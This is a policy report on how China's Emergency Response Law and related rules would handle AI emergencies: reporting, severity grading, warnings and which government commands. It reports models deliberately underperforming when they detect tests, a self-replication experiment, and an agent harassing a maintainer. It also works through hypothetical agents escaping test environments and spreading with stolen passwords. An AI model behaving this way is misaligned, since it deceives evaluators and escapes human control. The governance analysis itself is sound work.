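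Tianjin is the closest parallel for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Ruihai's managers didn't know what chemicals they had in their own yard, so regulators may be wrong to assume that a developer understands the hazard and only has to be made to share what it knows. A developer is in the same position as Ruihai if it hasn't tested its model for biological risks, or if only one team has the test results and nobody thinks to ask that team during an emergency. Technicians in Guizhou could then switch off a group of machines without knowing that the agents held passwords for other machines.

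Missing information is also harder to recover in an AI emergency than it was in Tianjin, where each chemical had a name and a weight, and most had been declared to a public office. No equivalent paperwork records what a model can do. A data centre's records would show where the model ran and how much traffic it produced, but to learn its abilities, an investigator would need the model itself or the developer's test results. Those results can be misleading, since TC260 reports that some models deliberately perform worse when they detect a test.

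When a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls all the evidence. In the pathogen-help event, any competent laboratory can download the model and repeat the test, so officials don't have to trust the developer. They would need to choose the laboratory carefully, given what Tianjin's safety assessor left out. When an agent escapes, its victims hold part of the evidence. The developer has the most control over evidence about models it hasn't released and over the internal logs that show how an escape began.

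The test result in the pathogen-help event resembles Zhengzhou's red warnings because it arrives before anyone is hurt and does not oblige officials to act. They could agree that it was worrying and only hold a meeting. Meteorologists have long records of what heavy rain does to a city, but nobody has a comparable record linking scores on a biology test to outbreaks, so a compulsory response would have to rest on judgement. A false alarm could also be more disruptive. A city that closes its schools for a day that turns out dry loses a day, while ordering a widely used model offline could interrupt hospitals and factories that depend on it. This is a reason to make only the least disruptive steps automatic at first, such as preserving the developer's records, pausing new downloads from Chinese platforms and telling the health authorities.

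Harm would be harder to count in an AI emergency than it was in Zhengzhou, where families knew who was missing and could contradict the official figures. A company may not know for months that an AI agent has copied its data. Some early undercounting would therefore be honest, and officials would struggle to distinguish it from deliberate underreporting.

### What the 2024 revision fixes

The revised Emergency Response Law deals most directly with the filtering that happened in Wuhan, through its bans on ordering concealment and obstructing reports. In Changhao's account, its online direct reporting only links local governments to their superiors. The health system that failed in 2019 went further, since it let a doctor report to Beijing without government permission. Under the revised law, an engineer's report about an AI agent may still reach the county government first, and officials there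 decide what to send on.

Lawmakers have since gone further for disease. Yang describes a reporting immunity mechanism in the Public Health Emergency Response Law of 2025, meant to protect people who raise the alarm. The revised Infectious Diseases Law generally puts new diseases and diseases of unknown cause in the most urgent class, so officials need not wait for a diagnosis. They did not add COVID-19 to the list of notifiable diseases until 20 January 2020. Health authorities are also building a warning system with several independent sources of information, including hotlines and online platforms. In February 2026, they announced rewards for the first people to report signs of a major outbreak. Yang still expects the political habits that kept people in Wuhan from speaking up to limit these reforms.

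Something similar for AI would let officials treat an unidentified intruder that spreads between companies as serious until someone shows otherwise. It would also give an engineer a reason to report the intruder before the company's lawyers had finished discussing it. At present, the leniency in the CAC's incident measures is for the network operator.

The revision does much less to address the problem in Tianjin. In 2015, rules already required Ruihai to register its hazards, but the company ignored them and regulators failed to check. The investigators wanted a national platform that would track each dangerous chemical from production to disposal and that fire crews could consult. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which versions of a model exist, where they run, what credentials its agents hold and how to shut them down. Responders would need to be able to read it at night without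 the developer's help. The revised law does not require developers to keep such a record.

After a warning, the law lets local officials choose among possible measures but requires those measures to be proportionate. This is sensible in general, but it also gives a hesitant mayor a respectable reason to wait. Zhengzhou's investigators wanted numerical thresholds for starting a response, and compulsory closures when warnings called for them. For AI, someone would first have to write the special or departmental plan where such thresholds belong, and then work out the numbers.

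### Whether penalties bring reports out or keep them in

Investigators of the Tianjin explosion wrote that the penalties for mishandling dangerous chemicals were too light to deter violations. The authorities were severe after both the explosion and the Zhengzhou flood. Prosecutors took criminal measures against 25 officials over the explosion, and Henan held 89 public employees to account for the flood. Zhengzhou's Party secretary and mayor both received serious Party warnings and demotions. On the view that harsher penalties deter violations, officials who remember these cases will be less likely to hide the next disaster.

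The opposite view is that such penalties teach officials to hide problems. Under the work safety law quoted in the State Council report, fines on a responsible company rose with the grade of the accident, from 200,000 yuan for the smallest to as much as 20 million yuan for the worst, so a company could save a great deal by making its accident look smaller. Officials have the same temptation when a higher death toll means a more thorough investigation. The immunity and rewards that health authorities have introduced since COVID-19 suggest that lawmakers believed fear had kept people quiet.

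Neither the investigators nor Yang measured how officials respond to penalties, and the Zhengzhou case fits both views. Officials there hid 139 deaths and disappearances even though the 2007 law already banned concealment, perhaps because the penalty for hiding them was too small or because the penalty they faced for the losses themselves was too large.

The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates these penalties. Suppose an official who reports an event expects a penalty of *R* for having let it happen. If the official hides it and someone finds out, the penalty is *E* for the event plus *C* for the concealment. With a chance *p* of discovery, hiding the event is cheaper when

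*p* × (*E* + *C*) < *R*.

If *R* and *E* are both 10 and *C* is 5, concealment carries a lower expected penalty than reporting whenever the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. Raising *C* to 20 lowers that threshold to one-third, as supporters of tough penalties intend. Doubling the penalty for the event itself, so that *R* and *E* are both 20 and *C* is still 5, raises the threshold to four-fifths, as their critics fear. With the original *E* and *C*, leniency that cuts *R* from 10 to 2 for honest reporting lowers the threshold to about 13%. This calculation leaves out loyalty, conscience and the possibility that an early report would reduce the harm, but it shows why "tougher penalties" can have opposite effects depending on what they punish.

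Zhengzhou's investigators tried to distinguish events beyond anyone's control from failure to act, and lack of ability from lack of responsibility. This could lower *R* for honest officials, who would have less to fear from reporting if they trusted future investigators to do the same. That trust is hard to expect from officials who have just seen a mayor demoted.

The chance of discovery varies widely between AI events. Escaped agents leave traces in other companies' systems, so their developer should expect somebody to find out eventually, and a heavier penalty for concealment would give it some reason to report. But hardly anyone outside the company could discover a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. If the chance of discovery were one in twenty, with *R* and *E* still at 10, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 190 before reporting became the better choice for the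 company. A regulator is unlikely to impose a fine 19 times the one for the danger itself, and the Emergency Response Law sets no fine for a company's silence. A promise not to punish developers who report such capabilities early would probably bring in more reports than any fine.

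## Grading severity and issuing colour-coded warnings

Once a report arrives, officials must judge how bad the event is, whether to warn anyone, and how strongly to respond. Chinese law uses a separate four-step scale for each judgement. The scales suit a burst dam or a factory fire, where officials can soon start counting deaths and damage. In the escaped-agents event, officials would have no loss figures for two days, and in the pathogen-help event they might never have any.

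### Who sets each scale and what it triggers

Under Article 3 of the Emergency Response Law, an event's grade depends on its social harm, the area affected and similar factors. The State Council, or a department it chooses, writes the grading standards. Officials use the grade to decide what to report upward and which level of government takes command, so a grade that is too low can leave a county government in charge of a national problem.

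The State Council or a department it chooses also writes the standards for warning colours. Local governments at county level and above issue the warnings, or can authorise a department or command body to do so. After a blue or yellow warning, the local government must activate its emergency plan, order departments to collect information, have specialists keep reassessing the danger, and publish forecasts and safety advice. After an orange or red warning, it must also choose from a list of stronger measures, such as bringing up supplies, guarding important sites and closing places at risk. The National Plan allows it to suspend classes, work, production and transport if necessary.

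Each government and department sets response levels in its own emergency plans, following general standards from the State Council or its chosen department. If officials treat the hospital intrusion as a social safety event because it looks like a crime, they still set a response level, but the ordinary grading table and the warning colours do not apply.

Warning levels and response levels both depend on the harm an event *may* cause (可能造成的危害程度), whereas Article 3 refers only to the degree of social harm, without "may". In an AI emergency, an official can therefore justify a high response level by what might happen, but has less support in the text for a high grade. The official could still argue for one, because Article 3 allows for other factors, the plan lets governments act on an initial judgement of the grade, and during a warning period specialists must predict the grade of the event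 that may follow. But the grading standards mostly measure harm already done.

### The thresholds in numbers

The State Council's 2007 regulations on workplace accidents grade an accident by deaths, serious injuries or direct economic losses, whichever gives the highest grade. The cybersecurity figures come from the CAC's incident reporting measures, as summarised in Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025).

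| Event grade | Workplace accident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more deaths, 100 or more serious injuries, or losses of at least 100 million yuan | Personal information of at least 100 million people, or losses of at least 100 million yuan |
| Major | 10 to 29 deaths, 50 to 99 serious injuries, or losses of at least 50 million yuan | Personal information of at least 10 million people, or losses of at least 20 million yuan |
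| Larger | 3 to 9 deaths, 10 to 49 serious injuries, or losses of at least 10 million yuan | Personal information of at least 1 million people, or losses of at least 5 million yuan |
| General | Anything less | Anything less |

Cybersecurity incidents can also qualify for a severity grade because of the disruption they cause. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, lists the tests for the "larger" grade that matter most to ordinary companies. An incident meets one of them if it interrupts essential services, including medical care, for more than 100,000 people or more than 30% of the population of a prefecture-level area (usually a city and its surrounding counties).

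Under the CAC's December 2023 draft grading guide, an incident would normally receive the top grade if critical information infrastructure went down completely for six hours, or if more than 10 million people lost water, power, heating or transport. It would also qualify if hackers put illegal content on an important website and users forwarded it more than 100,000 times on social platforms. The final version may differ.

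The CAC's scale provides one way to grade events without loss figures. According to Bird & Bird, each of the top grades also covers circumstances that pose a corresponding threat to national security and social stability. An official could use this provision for agents that are spreading through company networks, but not for a dangerous test result, which the measures don't cover. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents wouldn't help with a test result either. It also has four grades, but it applies only when someone has caused harm by misusing or damaging data.

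### TC260's guide to emergencies in generative AI services

TC260 has written a grading scheme specifically for AI. It consulted on a draft for about two weeks in December 2024 and adopted the final guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The guide is meant for companies that provide generative AI services and for government departments that handle their security incidents.

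The four levels come from a "practice guide" (实践指南), which has less authority than a national standard. In the preface to a January 2026 draft in the same series, the committee's secretariat describes these guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical advice. A company therefore breaks no law merely by ignoring one. Nor do the guide's four levels automatically count as event grades under Article 3, because only the State Council or a department it has chosen can set those grades.

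The guide has ten categories of incident, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). They follow section 5.1 of the national standard GB/T 20986-2023, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The standard's categories are malicious programs, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, hidden security dangers, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other".

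The newsletter AI Safety in China describes three main types of incident. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, such as a model sharing techniques for hacking or stealing data. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and overloading a service until it stops working.

In a cybersecurity standard, "hidden security dangers" more naturally suggests unpatched software, and "abnormal behaviour" suggests strange network traffic, though the terms could also be read to cover a dangerous capability and a runaway agent. The newsletter found no mention of loss of control in the guide, and no mention of dangerous misuse apart from brief references to cyberattacks.

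Companies grade incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss, and the harm to society. Level one, "especially major", includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Level two, "major", includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Levels three and four are "larger" and "general". The company should report incidents at levels one to three immediately and level four incidents through routine reporting.

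The procedure has four stages, which roughly follow the phases of the Emergency Response Law:

1. **Preparation.** The company writes a response strategy and separate measures for each category and level of incident. It sets up a response team, holds training and drills, and keeps up-to-date libraries of risks, keywords and tests.
2. **Monitoring and warning.** Staff or software watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as traffic on the system, with automatic alerts for anything unusual.
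3. **Response.** The team assesses the incident, starts the relevant plan, investigates and contains the problem. It may suspend the service or retrain the model, and it tests the service before bringing it back.
4. **Review.** The company audits how it handled the incident and updates its plans and training.

A developer that followed TC260's advice would be better prepared for the escaped-agents event, though the advice was not designed for it. The developer would have a team on call, an escalation procedure and records of what its models had been doing. But the monitoring is designed for a service that answers users. Agents in a test environment might not be part of that service, so they could escape without setting off its alerts.

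China is also working on the subject internationally. Its industry ministry is among the contributors to *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft on generative AI services at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

### Grading the three test events

On the first day, the schemes would give very different answers.

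| Test event | Workplace accident scale | CAC scale | TC260's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agents | Nothing to count yet | General on the numbers, higher if officials rely on the threat to national security | Unclear, because two of the three dimensions depend on unknown losses and harm |
| Pathogen help | No accident | No incident, because no network or data has been harmed | Possibly a content incident, with little loss or harm to put in the scale |
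| Foreign agents | General if one or two patients die | General, or possibly especially major if the hospital's systems are critical infrastructure | Probably outside it, because the hospital provides no AI service |

The hospital incident has the widest range of possible grades. It is probably general if the hospital's systems are ordinary and fewer than 100,000 people lose medical care. But if the authorities have designated those systems as critical information infrastructure, a complete six-hour outage would put the incident in the top grade under the CAC's 2023 draft, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

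The escaped-agents event would be hard to grade even after the loss figures arrived, because the losses could be counted separately or together. Suppose the agents cost one company in each of the five provinces 4.5 million yuan. Each loss is below the CAC's threshold of 5 million, so each company could grade its incident as general. Together the companies lost 22.5 million yuan, which counts as a major incident on the CAC's scale and a "larger" accident on the workplace scale. Since the grade normally decides who commands, officials could use the same losses to justify command by a county, a city or a province.

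Each operator grades its own incident, and the CAC's measures, as China Law Library translates them, don't make anyone responsible for adding up related incidents. A short rule giving incidents with the same cause one grade, based on their combined harm, would fix this. Until someone establishes the common cause, officials could apply the rule provisionally to intrusions with similar technical traces.

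Adding the five figures for the pathogen-help event would not raise its grade, because each is zero. A higher grade would require a new standard that counted capability or expected harm. If the health authorities accepted the test result as the start of a public health event, they would still need a way to grade an event with no patients.

### Decisive escalation

Section 3.3.2 of the National Plan contains a partial remedy. For extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary (小概率、高风险、超常规), officials should "decisively" raise the response level to bring the situation under control quickly, even if losses do not yet match that level.

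This would help most with the escaped agents. Guizhou could start at level one while the damage was unknown, because no such event had happened in the province before and the agents could spread. If the developer stopped them after two hours, the province could then lower the level, since the plan calls for governments to adjust it as events develop.

The remedy is only partial because it changes the response level but not the grade. A county could declare its highest response level and still be the wrong government to run the operation. The instruction also comes in a paragraph about responding after an event has occurred. For the pathogen-help event, officials would first have to accept that it had begun or was about to begin.

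The plan also does not define an extreme event or specify who decides that one is under way. Officials facing an AI event would have to borrow the conditions for each national response level from a plan for another kind of emergency. An official who already wants to act can cite Section 3.3.2 as justification, but a hesitant one can reply that the event isn't extreme.

### Yellow and red lines for models

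AI researchers have tried to set thresholds that a model can cross before it hurts anyone. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as a template for developers. Zhang and colleagues describe its two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning indicator, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release.

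These colours are unrelated to those in the Emergency Response Law. A government's yellow warning concerns an event that may be coming, while a yellow line concerns what a model can do, whether or not anyone intends to use that capability. A news report that a model was "on yellow" would therefore confuse many readers.

The framework has thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers would check for this with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as working with protocols and DNA sequences. They would assess the risk repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release.

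The model in the pathogen-help event would have crossed that red line, so the framework supplies the severity judgement that the official scales lack. But its remedy comes too late because the weights are already public. The framework is also voluntary and addressed to developers, so a mayor who learned that a model had crossed a red line would have good reason for concern but no instruction to act. Making a pathogen also takes much more than answering questions about one, so officials would want evidence from harder tests before treating a high score as a public danger.

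### Triggers that don't wait for harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for governments to apply in sequence when deciding whether to escalate an AI incident internationally. The first four are whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is in scope, whether it belongs to a short list that demands immediate action, and whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents. The other four are the kind and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. The outcome is "escalate" for incidents that need international coordination, "alert" for those that call for support or shared information, or "discard".

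The short list matters most for AI emergencies. It covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its model. Each leads to escalation even if nobody has confirmed harm, just as the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would justify such a trigger where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage.

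Of the ten incidents used to test the criteria, five were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked best for sudden, serious incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two weaker results are more instructive for China. In one, an autonomous coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. This incident was classified as loss of control but was rated only "alert". In the other, Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. This incident was rated "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

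That result points to a possible problem in the foreign-agents event. On the first morning the hospital knows only that it has an intruder, so a scheme whose first test is whether AI was involved might exclude the case before anyone checks it against the trigger for loss of control. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence about AI's role, which helps, but an official would still need to keep the case open while technicians looked for the cause.

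Gomez and colleagues discuss the pathogen-help trigger for cases that a developer observes in actual use, whereas this danger appears in a test. The developer can't observe most use of a model with public weights, so waiting for an observed case would defeat the purpose of the trigger. A Chinese version should therefore include a confirmed test result for a model that is already public.

Other jurisdictions also rely on harm, as China does. Gomez and colleagues find that under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, developers mostly have to report an incident only if it has caused harm. Even the theft of a model's weights counts under the Californian law only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. European financial rules are a better precedent for the five companies above, since they require banks to combine related computer incidents that share a root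 cause.

The proposal remains a design exercise. Ten incidents are a small sample, and its authors acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements.

### What could justify an AI warning colour

To issue a warning under Article 64, a local government needs a sign that an event has come closer or become more likely. Many AI risk indicators fail this test because they are nearly always present. AI Safety in China describes an experiment in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave models reasons to copy themselves, such as a surge in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", so a warning based on that tendency alone would never end.

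In the experiment, the researchers divided replication into four steps: recognising that the situation calls for action, forming an intention to replicate, making a working copy, and checking that the copy works. Officials would have trouble detecting the first two from outside, but they could observe a copy on a machine where nobody put it. Signs of that kind could support a scale like the illustrative one below.

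| Warning | Escaped agents | Dangerous biological capability in a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | An agent has left its test environment but is still on the developer's machines | A second laboratory confirms the test result |
| Yellow | Agents have reached one outside network | Versions without safeguards are spreading, and people with little training complete harder tests with them |
| Orange | Agents are copying themselves or using stolen passwords in several organisations | There are signs that somebody is trying to use the model for this purpose |
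| Red | Attempts to stop them have failed, and hospitals or utilities are within reach | Somebody appears to have the materials and is close to succeeding |

A warning about the escaped agents would be for companies and provinces that the agents hadn't reached, since those already affected would need a response. A warning must also name the area at risk. This requirement assumes that the danger has a location, which makes little sense for a file that anyone can download. Officials could announce a nationwide warning period or direct the warning at particular sectors, such as hospitals and suppliers of genetic material.

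Unlike a flood warning, a public warning that named an AI model could also increase the danger, because it would tell a would-be poisoner what to download. The local government could describe the danger publicly without identifying the model and give the details to laboratories and suppliers privately. Withholding the name would be harder if the developer or an outside tester had already published the result.

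### False alarms and late ones

The law's penalties favour early warning. Article 95 provides for disciplinary action against officials if damage follows their failure to issue a warning in time or take the required measures. It does not penalise a warning issued in good faith that turns out to be wrong. Yet Zhengzhou's leaders had five red warnings and still hesitated to close the city, so officials evidently consider consequences that the article doesn't cover.

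Those costs can be compared roughly. Let *p* be the chance that a sign will be followed by a real emergency, *L* the loss that early action would prevent, and *C* the cost of the action. The action is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose early action would prevent losses of 500 million yuan. Putting specialists to work and alerting data centres might cost 1 million, so doing this is justified if the chance of an emergency is above 0.2%. Taking offline a model that factories and hospitals depend on might cost 200 million, so the chance would have to be above 40%. Evidence that justifies a blue warning can therefore be far too weak to justify a red one.

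*L* is the loss that the action prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm people fear. An outbreak could cost a country hundreds of billions of yuan, but if thousands of people already have the model's weights, closing the developer's website would prevent little of that loss. Asking suppliers to check orders for genetic material would cost less and probably achieve more. Officials who looked only at the size of the possible disaster would tend to choose the most dramatic measure.

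Delay does the most harm when the danger grows by itself. If the number of systems that the agents had entered doubled every six hours, it would grow 256-fold during a 48-hour wait for loss figures. This is a strong reason to set a low threshold when agents are loose. A test result for a model that has been public for months is less urgent, and it would be worth taking a day to run a second test.

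The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms, which make people take the next warning less seriously. For risks that are always present, Gomez and colleagues suggest a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses rise above a set tolerance. Regulators could similarly track how often AI agents exceed their permissions and issue a warning when the rate jumps. They would first need a reliable baseline, and the incidents that American companies disclosed in 2026 are too few to provide one.

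Ending a warning may be harder than issuing it. Under Article 70, the government that issued the warning must lift it once facts show that the event can't happen or that the danger has passed. For escaped agents, officials could show this by finding and stopping every copy, although they might never be certain that they had found them all. For a public model that helps with a pathogen, the danger would remain as long as anyone kept the file. People would soon stop heeding a warning that stayed blue for years. Officials would eventually need to replace it with permanent controls on laboratories and genetic material, and reserve colour-coded warnings for signs that somebody was trying to use the model.

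## Deciding which government commands when an event has no single place

An event's grade determines which level of government commands the response, and its location determines which government at that level. A flood has an obvious location, but the escaped agents have a developer in Hangzhou, machines in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and victims in five provinces. Each government involved could plausibly claim that the event happened somewhere else.

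### Why the local government goes first

Territorial management makes the most sense in the first hour of an emergency. County officials know which bridges are weak and which factories store chlorine, and they can reach the scene before provincial officials have read the report. The rule also makes clear who is to blame if nobody acts, since Article 17 of the Emergency Response Law makes each county government responsible for emergencies in its own area.

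The central leadership has since moved responsibility for first response to even lower levels. Guidance it approved in 2024, printed in 郑州晚报 (2024), the Zhengzhou Evening News, makes townships, development zones and industrial parks responsible for inspecting for hazards, passing on information and starting the response, under the county's leadership. The aim is to find and deal with problems while they are small. If an AI developer had an office in an industrial park, the park's managers would therefore be its nearest emergency officials.

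Everyday AI supervision in China also follows territorial management. In the first stage of a 2026 national campaign against AI misuse, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026). Local cyberspace offices carried out the campaign in their own areas, and Zhejiang's office had companies correct weaknesses in content moderation and training data security. Its staff may well already know the Hangzhou developer, which is an advantage, but checking how a chatbot filters content does little to prepare them to stop an agent on someone else's servers.

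### The ladder and its exceptions

Section 3.3.3 of the National Plan assigns "especially major" and "major" events to the province, "larger" events to the city and "general" events to the county, but only "in principle" (原则上).

Central officials can join a response without taking it over. When floods hit Shaanxi province in July 2024, a national commission started a level-four response and sent a team to "guide and assist" local governments, according to Xinhua's *China activates emergency response to flooding in Shaanxi province* (2024). Five days later, with at least 20 people dead, the province's own commission raised its response from level four to level one, as CGTN's *Top-level emergency response activated for disaster relief in NW China* (2024) reports.

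The first exception to the ladder covers events that cross boundaries. Under Article 18 of the law, the government directly above all the affected areas takes responsibility, or the governments directly above each area share it. If AI agents break into companies in two districts of Hangzhou, the city takes charge. If they break into companies in two counties in different provinces, the two cities above those counties could share responsibility. Once provinces are in command, both options lead to the State Council, because it is the only government above a province.

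The National Plan adds an option that the article doesn't mention, in which the affected regions respond jointly without a superior. Five provinces could follow the plan by holding a video conference in which none could overrule the others. Zhejiang could ask Guizhou for help under Article 76 of the law, but Guizhou might respond slowly. Article 95 provides for disciplining officials who disobey a higher government's command of an emergency, but not those who ignore another province.

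Fu and Gu (2024), in *跨省横向府际应急协同机制的实践样态及制度保障*, find that the agreements, joint organisations and regular meetings provinces have set up for shared emergencies have weak effects, that provinces lack the motivation to cooperate, and that regional barriers persist. 申 (2024), in *基于fsQCA的灾害事故跨域协同治理共同体研究*, compared 14 cases of cooperation across regions to identify the combinations of conditions behind an outcome. Of seven conditions, only a mechanism for coordinated action was necessary by itself. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that provinces need a working arrangement before an emergency.

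Such arrangements usually follow geography. Under the National Plan, neighbouring areas are to set up ways to share information and respond together. Long (2024), in *区域应急合作何以化解"属地—跨界"冲突*, traced deeper cooperation in the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Zhejiang, to what governments there learned from crises. But Zhejiang, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia don't border one another. A flood in Zhejiang gives its officials no reason to practise with Guizhou, so the governments that control the developer and the machines might first work together during an AI emergency.

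The second exception covers events beyond a local government's capacity. Under Article 17, the higher government that takes over doesn't have to be the one directly above, so a province could take over from a county. The National Plan instead assigns the matter to the next level up, which may either command the response or only support it.

The capacity test is easy to apply when a county runs out of pumps during a flood. It is harder to apply to an AI emergency. A county with no AI specialists could still take the one action that matters, such as disconnecting a building full of servers, while a Hangzhou district with hundreds of engineers nearby might be unable to reach a single affected machine. Officials would also have to recognise and admit that they had lost control of something they couldn't see.

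The third exception covers fields that a law or an administrative regulation assigns to a State Council department. The CAC's role in the National Plan doesn't clearly meet this test. The plan is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, and it assigns the CAC to coordinate cybersecurity events, which is a weaker role than being responsible for them. To give Guizhou orders under this exception, the CAC would need authority from another text.

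Finally, the central leadership can place the response under an existing national command body or approve a new one. The National Plan allows this "when necessary" and sets no threshold in deaths, losses or provinces affected. This is the clearest way to put one body in charge of the whole response to the escaped agents, but somebody must first persuade the leadership that the scattered intrusions are a single emergency.

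### Where an AI event happens

The Emergency Response Law refers to the place where an event happens (发生地) but does not define it. Chinese authorities have had to define it for online crimes and regulatory offences, and they have generally done so by listing many places.

Chinese police, prosecutors and courts use a list of places that count as where a cybercrime happened. The Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security issued joint opinions on cybercrime cases in August 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Revises Criminal Procedure Rules on Cybercrimes*. The text in 检察日报 (2022), the prosecutors' newspaper, lists the locations of the servers used, the network service provider, the damaged system and its manager, the victim, and the lost property. If a crime happened in several places, the police who first accepted the case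 or those in the main place of the crime investigate.

The CAC's rules on penalties developed in a similar way. Its 2016 draft on enforcement against online content already based jurisdiction on where a website was registered, where its managers and users were, and where it connected to the network. *《网信部门行政执法程序规定(征求意见稿)》需关注的9个问题*, by the lawyers 王 and 赵, explains that a 2022 draft added the place where a service was licensed and a company's legal domicile. The office that opens a case first normally handles it, and if offices disagree, they negotiate or a common superior chooses. The CAC issued the final rules in March 2023.

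These lists work well for punishment. They make it hard for an offender to escape when every office thinks another has jurisdiction, and a dispute between two offices can wait a week. In an emergency, a long list of possible commanders is a problem. Giving command to whichever government received the first report would put the first victim's province in charge of the escaped agents because one of its companies had noticed an intruder sooner.

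At least one county, Cangxi in Sichuan province, in effect places a cybersecurity incident where the victims are. Its trial cybersecurity emergency plan, published in 2023, defines an incident by harm to the county's own networks, systems or data. If the developer's district in Hangzhou had a plan with the same wording, its officials could conclude that they had no incident, because the agents had damaged nothing in the district.

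The same plan contains the principle that whoever operates a system is responsible for it (谁运行谁负责), which points to the developer. The two ideas give the same answer when a company's own network fails, but different answers when an agent leaves one company and damages another.

### The escaped agents under each answer

The table applies the ladder and Article 18 to the four most plausible locations. It assumes that each data centre and each victim is in a different county.

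| Where the event "happens" | In charge if officials judge it general | In charge if they judge it major |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's registered seat | A district of Hangzhou | Zhejiang |
| The data centres | The cities above the two counties, jointly | The State Council, or Guizhou and Inner Mongolia jointly under the National Plan |
| The victims' locations | The cities above the five counties, jointly | The State Council, or the five provinces jointly under the National Plan |
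| Wherever copies run | A group of cities that changes as copies spread | The State Council, or a changing group of provinces |

A single government commands at both grades only if command goes to the place where the developer is based. Zhejiang's officials could also question the engineers who know how the agents work and which passwords they hold. But Zhejiang has no authority over the machines in Guizhou, and it has an interest in protecting a valuable local company. What happened in Wuhan and Zhengzhou is reason to take that conflict of interest seriously.

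Officials could act most directly at the data centres, where Guizhou can send people into a building and cut its connection. But its officials lack knowledge of the agents and would have to disconnect machines without knowing whether copies elsewhere could continue. Basing command on the data centres' location also becomes less useful once agents have left the developer's machines and are running on servers they have broken into or rented.

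The victims' governments have the strongest reason to act quickly, and in the first hours they may be the only ones who know anything is wrong, but each sees only part of the event. Defining the event's location as "wherever copies run" describes the danger most accurately. However, officials can't use that definition to choose a commander, because they would need a complete list of copies before they knew who was responsible for making the list.

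The best choice of commanding government changes as officials learn more. Until someone identifies the source, each victim's government should act in its own area, as it would against any intruder. Once the evidence points to the Hangzhou developer, Zhejiang should take provisional charge of the parts of the response that depend on the company, while the State Council decides who commands across provinces. The existing texts allow this sequence but don't require it, and no rule obliges Guizhou to accept Zhejiang's provisional lead.

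The pathogen-help event has a developer and a test laboratory, but no place of harm and no casualties or losses to grade. Unless the health statutes assign the event elsewhere, the ladder could put the urban district where the developer has its office in charge of a danger to the whole country. Because no district can recall files from unknown computers, its officials could then use the capacity exception to send the matter to a higher level of government at once.

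### The hospital and Article 104

Article 104 gives the foreign ministry the lead when an emergency event outside China harms, or may harm, Chinese citizens or organisations. Examples are an earthquake that traps Chinese tourists or an attack on a Chinese construction site.

The wording of Article 104 fits the foreign-agents event better than its purpose does. The article specifies where the event must happen and who must be harmed, but not where the harm must occur. If the event is an American laboratory's loss of control over its agents, it happened abroad and harmed a Chinese organisation. On that reading the foreign ministry leads, which makes some sense because the people who can switch the agents off are in the United States.

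The other reading treats the intrusion into the hospital's network as the event. It happened in China, so Article 17 applies and the local government must act immediately. This reading is better because the hospital needs immediate help to keep its wards running, which diplomats can't provide. The Cybersecurity Law, as adopted in 2016, also commits the state to handling threats to networks whether they come from inside or outside China, so it treats a threat from abroad as part of ordinary cybersecurity work.

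Officials can, however, treat the loss of control at the laboratory as an event abroad and the intrusion as a separate event in China. The hospital's local government would command the local response, and the foreign ministry would try to reach the laboratory. This division is sensible even if lawyers doubt that Article 104 applies, because the foreign ministry doesn't need an emergency statute to contact the laboratory. But the article sets no deadline for making contact, and it gives China no power over a laboratory abroad.

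The event's grade would still determine which level of local government commands, from the county or urban district up to the province, regardless of how hard the agents are to remove.

Central security agencies might also want to take charge of the case. According to a Hong Kong news report, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, has written that cyber conflict is entering a stage of automated attack and defence, with AI against AI. An official who shared that view would be unlikely to let a city's health bureau handle a case involving an American AI agent.

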